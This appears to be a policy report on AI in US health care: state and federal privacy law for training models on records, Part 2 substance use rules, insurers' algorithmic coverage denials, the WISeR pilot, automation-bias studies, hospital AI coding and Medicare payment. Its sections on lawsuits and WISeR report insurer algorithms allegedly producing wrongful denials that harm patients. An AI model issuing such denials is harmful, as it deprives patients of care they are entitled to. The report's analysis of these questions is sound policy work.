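HIPAA would probably allow this without patients' authorization. If the project is research, a review board can waive that requirement when the risk to privacy is minimal and the work would be impracticable without the waiver. If the main aim is to improve the health system's own care, the project may count as "health care operations", which need no authorization.

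Wisconsin has a similar exception. Under section 146.82 of its statutes, a provider may release records for research without consent if the researcher is affiliated with the provider. The researcher must promise in writing to use the records only for the study, not to share them outside it, and not to identify any patient in the final product.

The Minnesota Health Records Act is stricter. Under section 144.293, a provider generally needs a patient's signed consent to release records, unless another law specifically authorizes the release. Related providers may share what they need for a patient's current treatment, but this exception does not cover training a model.

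Section 144.295 sets a separate procedure for releasing records to outside researchers. The hospital must tell patients in writing that it may release their records and that they can object, and it must make reasonable efforts to get their written authorization. It may treat a patient as having agreed if it has mailed the authorization form twice and the patient has not objected within 60 days of the second mailing.

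The system's lawyers would have to decide whether developers at a Wisconsin affiliate count as outside researchers. If they do, the Minnesota hospitals would have to send the mailings, wait, and leave out anyone who objected. Wisconsin would be stricter if the system gave the work to an unaffiliated university team, because its research exception would not apply, while Minnesota's mailing procedure would still be available.

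The system could also avoid most of the problem by removing identifiers. HIPAA does not apply to properly de-identified data, and state consent laws often don't either, although names and dates in clinicians' notes are hard to find. It could instead train the model separately in each state and combine only the results. Both approaches cost money and may make the model somewhat worse. State law makes this project slower and more expensive but does not prohibit it.

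### The case for a single federal standard

In 2023, a senator requested comments on health data privacy, and the AHA asked for full preemption. It answered his questions about AI in a separate letter.

The AHA's older arguments are that overlapping laws require more legal advice and can interfere with care. A health system that keeps one electronic record for patients in several states must either program each state's rules into the record or apply the strictest rule everywhere, which can keep useful information from a doctor treating a patient across a state line. The AHA gave no figure for these costs, but they are plausible, and HHS's refusal to say which laws are stricter adds to them.

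The case for state laws is that they protect patients where HIPAA does not. The compliance vendor Accountable's guide *Which State Laws Are More Stringent Than HIPAA?* lists HIV, genetic data, mental health and reproductive care among the subjects for which many states require extra confidentiality, often including explicit written consent. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down most of HHS's added HIPAA protections for reproductive health records, so patients now depend largely on state law for such protections. States disagree sharply about abortion, and Congress could not set a single standard for these records without taking a side.

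State law also covers companies that HIPAA does not. Nevada, for example, requires consent for certain uses of consumer health data outside HIPAA. If Congress replaced all state health privacy law with HIPAA, it would free some companies the AHA wants regulated more strictly from these state requirements.

Congress could pass a narrower law, such as one setting a single rule for using records in research, including AI development. That would solve most of the problem in Minnesota and Wisconsin without changing state rules on disclosing abortion or HIV records to others. HHS can also raise the federal minimum so that fewer states exceed it, as it did in November when it halved the deadline for giving patients their records. Shorter state deadlines still apply, as Pennic notes, so the change narrows the differences between states but doesn't remove them.

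### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The best-known federal attempts to override state law in 2025 targeted state AI laws, not health privacy laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order, which cannot itself void a state law. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft legislation overriding them.

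KFF, a health policy research organization, reported in its brief *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) that Congress was still considering AI legislation in May 2026. In November, Tanner reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) that the country still had no comprehensive federal framework for medical AI.

A federal ban on state AI laws would do little to advance the AHA's request. Minnesota's consent requirement applies to the release of records whether or not anyone uses them to train a model, so a ban on laws that single out AI would most likely leave the requirement in force. The October letter does not ask Congress to override state AI laws.

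### What state AI laws require

State laws on AI mainly govern how companies and clinicians use it, and many have little to do with medical records. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills affecting AI in health care in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the consulting firm Manatt Health that Tanner cites. By the end of July, 33 had become law in 22 states.

Mental health tools face the strictest limits. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. An app maker's survey of statutes, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), counts six states with laws on such tools. It omits Colorado and Maine but includes Utah, which regulates mental health chatbots without banning them. Moen left out laws that were not readable on an official site, which may explain part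 of the difference. Illinois bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative work.

Moen found twelve laws in eleven states on companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI and refer users in crisis to help. In California, a hospital that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has reviewed the message.

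**Ambient scribes**, which record a visit and draft the clinical note, raise questions about consent. Illinois therapists need a patient's written consent before they use AI on a recorded session. Older recording laws can also apply. California generally forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. In November 2025, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital system, alleging that it had used a scribe without proper consent. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that states are still setting different rules for scribes.

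From January 1, 2027, California's SB 503 will require developers of AI that supports clinical decisions to give hospitals a summary of the system's training data, evaluation and known risks of bias. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* predicts that hospitals will welcome this, because developers are generally unwilling to provide such information. The AHA had complained to HHS about this lack of disclosure. Hospitals will also have to take reasonable steps to reduce bias and, under AB 1979, make sure that clinicians keep their independent judgment.

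The same group of California laws protects the confidentiality of medical information that people share with health care chatbots. Because privacy law and AI law overlap here, a broad HIPAA preemption clause could override this protection even if Congress left other state AI laws alone.

### The origin and scope of Part 2

Part 2 dates from the early 1970s. Entering addiction treatment may create a written record of illegal drug use, which could interest the police, an employer or a spouse in a custody dispute. HHS says the rules respond to concerns that discrimination and fear of prosecution deter people from treatment. According to the eCFR's *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records*, the rules are meant to leave a patient no more vulnerable than someone with the same disorder who never sought help.

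Part 2 applies only to federally assisted programs that present themselves as providing substance use treatment, such as an addiction clinic or a designated hospital unit. Federal assistance is defined broadly and includes taking part in Medicare or having tax-exempt status. Part 2 usually does not cover an emergency doctor who treats an overdose or a family doctor who notes a patient's drinking problem in an ordinary medical record.

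Congress loosened the federal privacy rules for substance use treatment records in the CARES Act of March 2020, and HHS carried out the changes in a rule it issued in February 2024.

| Subject | Part 2 before the changes | Part 2 now | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing for treatment, payment and operations | Written consent for particular disclosures | One written consent can cover all future sharing for these purposes | No consent needed |
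| Passing records on | Recipients usually needed new consent | Hospitals, health plans and their business associates that receive records under a consent for these purposes may follow HIPAA, except in proceedings against the patient | Allowed for permitted purposes |
| Use against the patient | Barred in criminal cases without consent or a court order | Also barred in civil, administrative and legislative proceedings | Allowed in more circumstances, including in response to some subpoenas |
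| Counselors' private session notes | No special category | Separate consent, if the counselor keeps them apart from the record | Similar protection for psychotherapy notes |

Programs had to comply by February 16, 2026, one week before the AHA sent its letter, though they could use the new consent earlier. The AHA was asking Congress to remove rules that had just become mandatory in their new form.

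Part 2's main remaining restrictions are the initial consent requirement and the protection against use of the records in legal proceedings. A patient can refuse consent or withdraw it later, and the program must send a copy or a clear explanation of the consent with each disclosure. HHS can't remove the two basic restrictions because they are in the statute, so this request also depends on Congress. Even repeal might not be enough in every state, because Part 2 leaves stricter state laws in force and some states have their own rules for substance use records.

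### Whether hospitals must keep the records separately

In October, the American Hospital Association wrote that Part 2 regulations "require separate maintenance of records" on substance use. The current regulations do not require this in the most common case. Under *§ 2.12 Applicability* in the eCFR, a program, covered entity or business associate that receives records under a single consent for treatment, payment and operations "is not required to segregate or segment such records." HHS added that sentence in 2024, before the October letter.

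The AHA's claim has some basis, however. HHS's fact sheet describes the change as if segregation were never required, but the sentence in the regulation covers only records received under the single consent. If a patient refuses that consent, a hospital's addiction unit can't make the records visible to all the hospital's doctors. Staff may share them within the unit, or with the organization that directly controls it, only when the information is needed for that patient's substance use care. The hospital therefore needs some barrier around the records of patients who refuse.

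A hospital also has to know which records came from a Part 2 program, even when the patient has agreed, so that it can keep them out of a lawsuit against the patient and attach the required notice when it sends them elsewhere. A label in the software may be enough for this. Healio's *What providers should know about changes to substance use confidentiality regulations* (2024) points out that hospitals may still choose to segregate the records. Some probably do because it is the safest way to avoid mistakes. By February, the request was about "separate handling", as Becker's Hospital Review summarized it, which describes the remaining burden better than "separate maintenance".

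Part 2 also allows more use of AI than the AHA suggests. A treatment program can share records without patients' consent with a company that works for it, such as a data processor or a firm that analyzes its patient population. The company must agree in writing to obey Part 2 and may receive only what it needs for the service. A clinic could use an AI tool under this provision, but the vendor could not assume it was allowed to train its own commercial models on the records.

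Treatment programs may release identifiable records for scientific research without patients' consent if a review board grants a waiver that HIPAA allows. The researchers may not identify patients in their reports or pass the records on. A hospital could train an addiction-related model on these records if the work qualified as research.

### The argument for keeping the remaining limits

Groups representing patients and treatment programs opposed closer alignment with HIPAA before Congress acted in 2020. They included the Legal Action Center, a nonprofit that defends the rights of people with histories of addiction, and the American Association for the Treatment of Opioid Dependence, which represents opioid treatment programs. They argued that patients need control over their records before anyone shares them, because a penalty imposed afterward doesn't restore a lost job, home or child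 custody. People who fear these losses may avoid treatment.

The ban on using records against patients in court addresses only part of this concern, since an employer or landlord who learns of the treatment can act against a patient without going to court. If the groups are right about deterrence, weaker rules could also leave AI developers with less data, because people who avoid treatment don't generate treatment records. The number of people who would stay away is hard to measure, and the AHA did not address the possibility in October beyond asserting that Part 2 fails to protect privacy.

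The Association for Behavioral Health and Wellness, which represents health plans, leads a coalition of nearly 50 organizations that wants to align Part 2 more closely with HIPAA but keep Part 2's core privacy protections. In *STRENGTHENING CRITICAL PROTECTION FOR SENSITIVE SUBSTANCE USE DISORDER INFORMATION*, Stollings (2026) reports that the association persuaded HHS to clarify in September 2026 how Part 2 applies to Medicaid's new community engagement requirements. People with substance use disorders can be exempt from these requirements. HHS confirmed that officials need consent to use Part 2 records to decide who is exempt, and that the single consent for treatment, payment and operations is enough.

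### Evidence of harm to AI projects

There is little direct evidence that either body of law has stopped an AI project, and the October letter includes no examples. The closest case to a state blocking a health AI project is in Utah, which is testing a Doctronic system that helps renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the program, according to Tanner. The board argued that renewals require a clinician to reassess the patient. Full HIPAA preemption would not have affected that dispute because it concerns safety.

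There is somewhat better evidence that privacy rules distort data, at least for Part 2. HIPAA Journal argued that an earlier version of Part 2 often discouraged primary care doctors from recording substance use information at all. A model trained on such records would treat some patients as having no addiction when their doctors had left it out of the record.

CMS created such a gap in the 2010s when, because of Part 2, it removed claims related to substance use from the Medicare and Medicaid data it gave to researchers. A model built from those files would have undercounted addiction and the illnesses that often accompany it, such as hepatitis C. HHS changed the research provisions in 2017 and CMS restored the claims. The episode shows that Part 2 can damage a dataset, but it is weak evidence against the current rules.

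State privacy laws could skew the data used to train AI tools, though this is hard to document. Minnesota's procedure lets patients keep their records out of research, and those who object may differ from those who don't. If people with mental health diagnoses objected more often, for example, a tool for detecting depression would be trained on too few of the patients it is meant to identify. The October letter contains no evidence that this has happened.

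## Clinician review when insurers use AI to deny coverage

In its February letter, the American Hospital Association asked that clinicians be involved in full or partial denials, according to a summary by Becker's Hospital Review. That is looser than its October request, which was that a clinician independently review any recommendation to deny care, whether or not it came from AI, and have the training to judge the patient's condition and the proposed treatment. In October, the association did not object to AI that only speeds up the process.

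### How a request moves through an insurer

Suppose a 78-year-old woman with a Medicare Advantage plan breaks her hip. After surgery, her hospital wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility for 20 days of rehabilitation, and her plan requires prior authorization. The steps are roughly these:

1. Hospital staff check whether the plan requires approval and what evidence it wants.
2. They send the request and her records, often by fax, by phone or through the insurer's own website.
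3. The insurer's software checks that the request is complete, reads the codes and notes, and sorts it by how much attention it needs.
4. If the request clearly meets the plan's criteria, the software may approve it within seconds, and no person at the insurer looks at it.
5. If it doesn't, the software may point out what is missing or recommend a denial. It might also predict that she needs only 12 days. The request then goes to a nurse or physician.
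6. The plan sends its decision. Her doctor can ask to speak with the plan's physician, and she can appeal.

The AHA's request applies to the fifth step and does not affect automatic approval. The words "partial denial" matter because a plan that approves 12 days instead of 20 has not refused rehabilitation but may still send the patient home too early. A rule about denials would not prevent software from delaying care without denying it, for instance through requests for more documents while she waits in a hospital bed.

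Insurers also use software after treatment, when a hospital sends its bill. A denial at that stage is mostly a dispute about money between the hospital and the insurer, whereas a denial of prior authorization can stop the patient from getting care. Much of the evidence on denials does not separate the two kinds.

### Who already has to review a denial

The Medicare Advantage regulations do not explicitly bar AI from acting alone, contrary to the October letter, but they have much the same effect. Under 42 CFR 422.566(d), a physician or other appropriate health professional with expertise in the relevant field must review any full or partial denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. Under section 422.101(c), the plan must consider the individual patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes.

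The language about AI comes from guidance that CMS sent to the plans in February 2024. CMS said plans may use algorithms to assist with decisions, but a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's rehabilitation, and AI alone cannot justify refusing a hospital admission. It also told plans to make sure their tools did not worsen existing bias. Later that year CMS proposed adding rules on AI to the regulations themselves, but it left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

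CMS can withdraw guidance much more easily than it can repeal a regulation. If it withdrew this guidance, a clinician would still have to review denials, but plans would lose the clearest statement of how that duty applies to software.

For Medicare Advantage, which covers more than half of all Medicare beneficiaries, the AHA is mainly asking for something the law already requires. In a letter about insurers' promises to reform prior authorization, the American Hospital Association (2025) described medical review of denials as consistent with CMS requirements and many state laws, and urged HHS to check that plans were conducting these reviews.

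Outside Medicare, the rules vary by state. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only licensed clinicians can make that decision. Texas prohibits automated systems from making a denial, even in part. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgment rather than rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Maryland and Nebraska have also passed limits.

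These state laws don't apply to Medicare Advantage, where federal law overrides nearly all state regulation of plans. They generally don't apply to self-insured employer plans either, in which the employer pays the claims itself and usually hires an insurer to process them. These plans cover most Americans insured through a large employer. Federal rules require the plans to consult a trained health professional about medical judgments only when a patient appeals, and the Labor Department enforces those rules. Self-insured plans are the largest gap in the protection the AHA wants, and HHS can't close it on its own.

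President Trump has sought to override AI laws, including state bans on using AI to deny care, according to Common Dreams.

### The evidence that AI increases denials

The AHA's best evidence is an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff obtained internal documents and denial figures from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers: UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care, meaning nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay, rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review. According to the minutes of one internal meeting, an automated tool sped up reviews in testing and also raised the denial rate, which the company attributed to the tool finding evidence that the first reviewers had missed.

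The report shows that denials and automation increased together at a very large insurer, and the minutes suggest a connection. It does not separate the software's effect from that of other policies, such as requiring approval for more services. The staff also did not have clinicians re-examine the denied requests, so the figures can't show how many should have been approved. The data end before CMS's current Medicare Advantage rules took effect in 2024.

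The October letter also cites an American Medical Association (AMA) survey in which 62% of doctors thought insurers' AI was increasing denials of necessary care. The AHA appears to mean the AMA's December 2024 poll of 1,000 physicians, although the AMA's announcement of that poll gave 61% and described those doctors as "concerned" that AI was increasing denials. The survey measures opinion, and a doctor who receives a denial letter usually can't tell whether software had any part in it.

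Doctors can report more reliably on the burden of prior authorization. In other AMA survey results, which the American Hospital Association cited to CMS in June 2026, the load was about 40 requests per physician per week, and about one in four physicians said prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for a patient. But these answers concern prior authorization in general, and insurers were slow and restrictive before they had AI.

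### What the 70% figure proves

The AHA said that insurers eventually pay 70% of the claims they first deny, and concluded that much of the administrative cost is "a complete waste". Because the figure covers claims, it mostly concerns payment for care that patients have already received.

The table gives two invented breakdowns of 100 claims that an insurer denies at first. In both, the insurer later pays 70 of the claims and never pays the other 30.

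| What happened to the 100 denied claims | Careless hospital | Careless insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid after the hospital corrected a code or sent a missing document | 60 | 10 |
| Paid although the first submission was complete and correct | 10 | 60 |
| Never paid, and rightly so | 30 | 10 |
| Never paid because the hospital gave up on a valid claim | 0 | 20 |
| **Wrongful denials** | **10** | **80** |

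The same 70% is consistent with either 10 or 80 wrongful denials. It shows that hospitals and insurers handle many claims at least twice before payment. That is expensive whoever is at fault, but in the first column most of the extra work is hospitals fixing their own mistakes. The figure also doesn't measure AI's role, because it doesn't separate denials that software recommended from the rest.

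Counting wrongful denials requires reviewing the case files. HHS's Office of Inspector General did this in a 2022 report, for a random sample of denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. It found that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, and that 18% of the denied payment requests met both its coverage and billing rules. A 13% error rate is serious when an error may keep someone out of rehabilitation, but it is far lower than the 70% figure might suggest. The sample is too old to measure the effect of today's software, and repeating the study would be more useful to HHS than any of the AHA's statistics.

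### The lawsuits over algorithmic denials

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in 2023 over nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. The families allege that the company kept using it despite knowing that 90% of the program's decisions were wrong. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint, roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The reversal rate doesn't establish the error rate for all denials. That rate could be much lower, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but it could also be high, since many frail patients with good cases never appeal.

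UnitedHealth says the program helps plan patients' care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims because Medicare law displaces them. The judge let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, partly because the insurer had told members in plan documents that clinicians would make coverage decisions. Humana faces a similar suit over the same program.

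A suit against Cigna alleges that the insurer denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, with physicians spending about 1.2 seconds on each claim they reviewed. The AHA's September 2025 letter repeats the allegation without naming the company. Cigna says its program is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it affected payment only for care patients had already had. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of this suit to continue as well.

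None of these rulings decided whether the allegations are true. The AHA described the suits as still pending in September 2025.

If the allegation about Cigna is accurate, it shows a weakness in the February request. Cigna would have met the February standard, because a physician signed each denial and a clinician was therefore "involved", but it would have failed the October letter's standard, which requires independent review. A new rule would not make much difference unless HHS adopted the stricter wording and defined it.

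### Medicare's own experiment with AI review

In January 2026, while HHS was asking the public how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care, CMS, which is part of HHS, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The model requires prior authorization for 13 kinds of service in traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Traditional Medicare had rarely used prior authorization before. Private companies, most of them technology firms, review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

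The program formally meets the AHA's main demand. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial. But CMS pays the companies a share of Medicare's savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. A lawsuit alleges that this share can reach 20%, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. The clinician who reviews a denial therefore works for a company that earns money from it.

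CMS has two safeguards against this. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and it earns less overall if it scores badly on quality. The appeal safeguard is weak if few patients appeal. In Medicare Advantage, KFF found that patients and providers appealed only 11.7% of denied requests in 2023. The quality safeguard is also modest. Low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10%, according to CMS records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency.

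Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University published the first results in *JAMA* in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country over the two years before WISeR began and the first six months after. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that use of epidural steroid injections for back pain, the most common service in the program, fell 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and use of the other services fell about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that prior authorization caused the drop.

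The effect on injections fell from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the effect on the other services fell only from 21% to 18%. Doctors may have learned what the reviewers wanted. The early backlog may also have delayed some injections until spring.

The study can't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, as its lead author, Hannah Neprash, acknowledged. It also tests prior authorization as a whole and doesn't compare companies that relied heavily on AI with companies that did not, so it doesn't show what the software contributed.

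The program had a chaotic start, according to records from its first months. Hanson reports that CMS wrote to Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, on February 6 about 459 cases still awaiting a decision letter. Some were 23 days old, though the company was supposed to decide within three days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters, and CMS questioned the pattern of denials at Virtix Health in Washington. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter blamed technical problems that it said had not affected clinical review. EFF found that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days, that two companies together had denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that Virtix had denied more requests than it approved.

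Procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete needed four to eight weeks just for approval, according to a survey of 16 Washington hospitals by their state association. Senator Maria Cantwell's office published the survey and adds that hospitals found denials poorly explained and inconsistent with the clinical criteria. Hospitals have an interest in these services, and Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes the program, but the complaints match CMS's own letters. Many of the complaints concern missing letters and a website that didn't work, which a clinician's review of each denial would not have fixed.

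WISeR could end soon. A House committee approved a spending bill that would defund it, and in July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The spending bill stalled, and the temporary funding law that has kept the program running expires on December 11, 2026. If the program survives, it could run through 2031, and CMS has said it may add services and regions. National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warns that vendors could then present WISeR as a federally accepted standard when selling AI review to others.

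### Whether clinicians correct the software

The AHA assumes that a clinician will catch the software's mistakes, and one piece of evidence from Texas suggests that this happens. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere Health, the WISeR contractor there, approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review. If both figures describe the same set of requests, physicians did not confirm every unfavorable result, but approved about 58% of the requests that had not passed at first.

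Some of the Texas requests may have passed the second time because a doctor's office sent a missing document, and the figures don't show whether the remaining 16 in every 100 deserved denial. In its lawsuit, EFF compares the Texas rates with an approval rate of about 92% in Medicare Advantage, but that comparison is unfair to WISeR. CMS chose the program's services because it suspected overuse, so even careful reviewers would probably approve a smaller share of requests.

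Experiments on diagnosis give more reason to worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when it is wrong. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that the readers believed came from AI. The least experienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

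Adding an explanation to the AI's advice may not help much. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI did not significantly reduce that loss. In a smaller randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues released in 2025, physicians trained in using AI scored about 73% when some of a chatbot's advice contained deliberate errors, and 85% when none of it did.

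None of these studies involved insurance reviewers. A reviewer decides whether a request meets written criteria, which may be easier to check than a diagnosis, and knows that the patient's own doctor disagrees with the denial. But a reviewer never examines the patient and may have dozens of files to finish. Managers can also set targets that leave clinicians little freedom to overrule the software, even when they formally have that power. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that naviHealth had set employees a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted.

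The experiments suggest that a useful rule could require reviewers to record a judgment before seeing the software's recommendation, and insurers to log how long each review took and how often reviewers disagree with the program. CMS could also have outside physicians re-examine a random sample of denials. The AHA asked for part of this in its September 2025 letter, which urges CMS to audit samples of denials and use the data to find problem plans. Such audits are more likely to change insurers' behavior than another general requirement to include a clinician.

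### Faster approvals, deadlines and disclosure

Insurers argue that automation mostly helps patients, because software can approve a routine request while the patient is still in the doctor's office. In June 2025 a large group of insurers promised HHS that they would standardize electronic requests, require approval for fewer services, honor approvals when patients change plans, explain denials better, answer faster, and have medical professionals review every request they decline for clinical reasons. They also aim to give at least 80% of approvals in real time when a provider sends a complete electronic request.

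The AHA welcomed the pledge but pointed out that an insurer could reach the 80% target without speeding up any difficult cases, by starting to require approval for services it never intended to question and approving those instantly. The AHA also noted that insurers signed a joint statement on reform in 2018 and that hospitals saw little voluntary change afterward. The pledge has no legal force, so CMS would need figures for each type of service to tell whether the pledge is working.

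A 2024 CMS rule requires Medicare Advantage and several other kinds of public coverage to decide standard requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours. Undark (2026) reports that these limits took effect for most public-sector plans on January 1. In 2026 CMS proposed extending these limits, starting in October 2027, to plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. It also proposed adding drugs to the electronic system and requiring marketplace plans to decide drug requests within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent. In its June comments, the AHA supported the proposal and asked for the shorter limits on all services.

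The AHA did not address the conflict between shorter deadlines and more careful review. If an insurer has 24 hours to decide, its physicians have less time for each difficult file and more reason to accept the software's recommendation. Automatic approvals could offset this by leaving only the difficult files for people to read, provided insurers keep enough reviewers.

Existing rules require more disclosure than the February request might suggest. Medicare Advantage plans must already publish any coverage criteria they write themselves, so they cannot lawfully use software that applies secret ones. The 2024 rule also requires plans to publish how many requests they approve and deny. The first figures came out in 2026, and the AHA complained that plans had combined figures for different services and made the results hard to find on their websites. It asked for figures on each service, posted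 on one CMS site.

That would help a patient compare plans, but it would not show what part AI plays in denials. None of the measures the AHA described in its comments separates denials recommended by software from other denials, and none of the eight changes it listed at the top concerned AI. The AHA had asked HHS for more openness about algorithms four months earlier, but it did not make that one of its main requests when CMS had a proposal on reporting denials open for comment. A simple addition would be for plans to report how often software recommended a denial and how often the reviewer agreed.

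### Hospitals' coding software and the Blue Cross dispute

Insurers also accuse hospitals of using AI to increase their payments. A hospital's payment for a stay often depends on the diagnoses it records, and software can now search a patient's chart for conditions that would put the stay in a higher-paying category. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, published two analyses of this in 2026. The first, summarized in *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Costs*, estimated that aggressive AI-enabled coding might account for about $2.3 billion in spending nationwide.

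The second, in September, found that a sharp rise in patients recorded as having complex conditions added about $942 million to member plans' costs between 2023 and 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that about 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, such as anemia after major bowel surgery, which software can detect from a single laboratory value. The association found no matching change in the care patients received.

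The AHA replied that the analysis "lacks the context needed" to judge how the tools affect quality, access or spending. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) had made a fuller case a month earlier, citing an aging population and hospitals' legal duty to code accurately. In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), a provider-side expert attributed the increase in the first analysis to better documentation.

Better documentation is a plausible explanation. If a patient had anemia and the hospital previously failed to record it, the new bill is more accurate. Even Razia Hashmi, a Blue Cross official quoted by Muoio (2026) in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, acknowledged that some of the change might be correct coding, though she thought inflated coding was more likely. Aging is a weaker explanation because the first analysis drew its inpatient findings from commercial insurance, whose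 members are mostly under 65, and a population doesn't age much in three years.

Claims data show that hospitals recorded more complex patients, but not whether the diagnoses were correct or whether AI found them. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of the charts, as with insurers' denials.

PHTI, a nonprofit institute that evaluates health technology, points out in *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) that accurate coding can still raise costs. It also warns that AI use by both hospitals and insurers could lead to more exchanges between them without saving money. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) reports that billing software companies blame the billing system, not AI.

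The October letter asks for a trained clinician to check the software before an insurer refuses to pay, but for no similar check before a hospital's software adds a diagnosis that raises the bill. A wrongful denial can harm a patient more than an inflated bill, which justifies a stricter rule for insurers but not the lack of any rule for hospitals. HHS could reasonably ask insurers and hospitals to disclose how often their software's suggestions change what someone pays.

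## Medicare payment for AI tools

The AHA wants Medicare to cover more of what hospitals spend on AI without taking the money from other services. CMS could do some of this by changing how it sets prices. But federal law requires CMS to offset most new payments with cuts elsewhere, so Congress would have to help with the rest.

### How Medicare pays for AI now

Traditional Medicare mostly pays for care, not for the tools a hospital uses to provide it. For an inpatient, the hospital gets a single payment based on the patient's diagnosis and how sick the patient is. For outpatients, CMS sorts services into groups with similar costs, called ambulatory payment classifications (APCs), and pays one rate for each group. A hospital that uses software to draft notes or flag strokes usually gets the same payment as one that doesn't, so it pays for the software itself and keeps any savings.

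AI can also bring in money in other ways:

| Route | Example | What Medicare pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bundled payment | Note-taking software, most AI used during inpatient stays | Nothing extra |
| Separate outpatient payment | Software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries | A fixed amount per use |
| Temporary inpatient add-on | Software that flags urgent findings on body scans | Part of the cost, usually for two or three years |
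| Cost-based payment | Any AI at a critical access hospital, a type of small rural hospital | Medicare's share of the hospital's allowable costs |

Medicare doesn't cover some software services at all.

The inpatient add-on, called a New Technology Add-on Payment, normally covers up to 65% of a technology's cost, and only when the patient's care costs more than the standard payment. CMS first approved one for AI in 2020, paying up to $1,040 per patient for Viz.ai's stroke software. That add-on has since expired, so hospitals now pay for the software out of the standard payment for a stroke. In August 2026, the company Aidoc announced an add-on for a product that checks CT scans for a range of urgent conditions, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026).

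Separate outpatient payment tends to go to software that produces a new measurement. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Where We Are Seeing Traction with AI Reimbursement for Quantitative Algorithms* (2026), the radiologist Lauren Nicola said that such algorithms were making progress with Medicare. Software that finds lung nodules on a CT scan has had less success. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (2026), Nicola said CMS was reluctant to pay largely because a new payment might duplicate existing billing codes. Medicare already pays a radiologist to look for nodules, so paying separately for the software could mean paying twice for the same task.

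### The payment for coronary plaque analysis

Medicare pays separately for coronary plaque analysis, for example. A patient with chest pain has a CT scan of the heart's arteries, and the hospital sends the images to a company such as Heartflow or Cleerly, whose software measures the amount and type of plaque. A physician interprets the results, and the hospital bills Medicare for the analysis in addition to the scan.

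Hospitals billed for this service under temporary codes until the end of 2025. It received a permanent code, 75577, for 2026, and CMS put it in APC 1511 at $950.50, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025). APC 1511 is a "New Technology" group, which CMS uses for services that don't yet have enough billing history to price normally. CMS sets the rate for each of these groups at the midpoint of its cost range, which is $901 to $1,000 for APC 1511.

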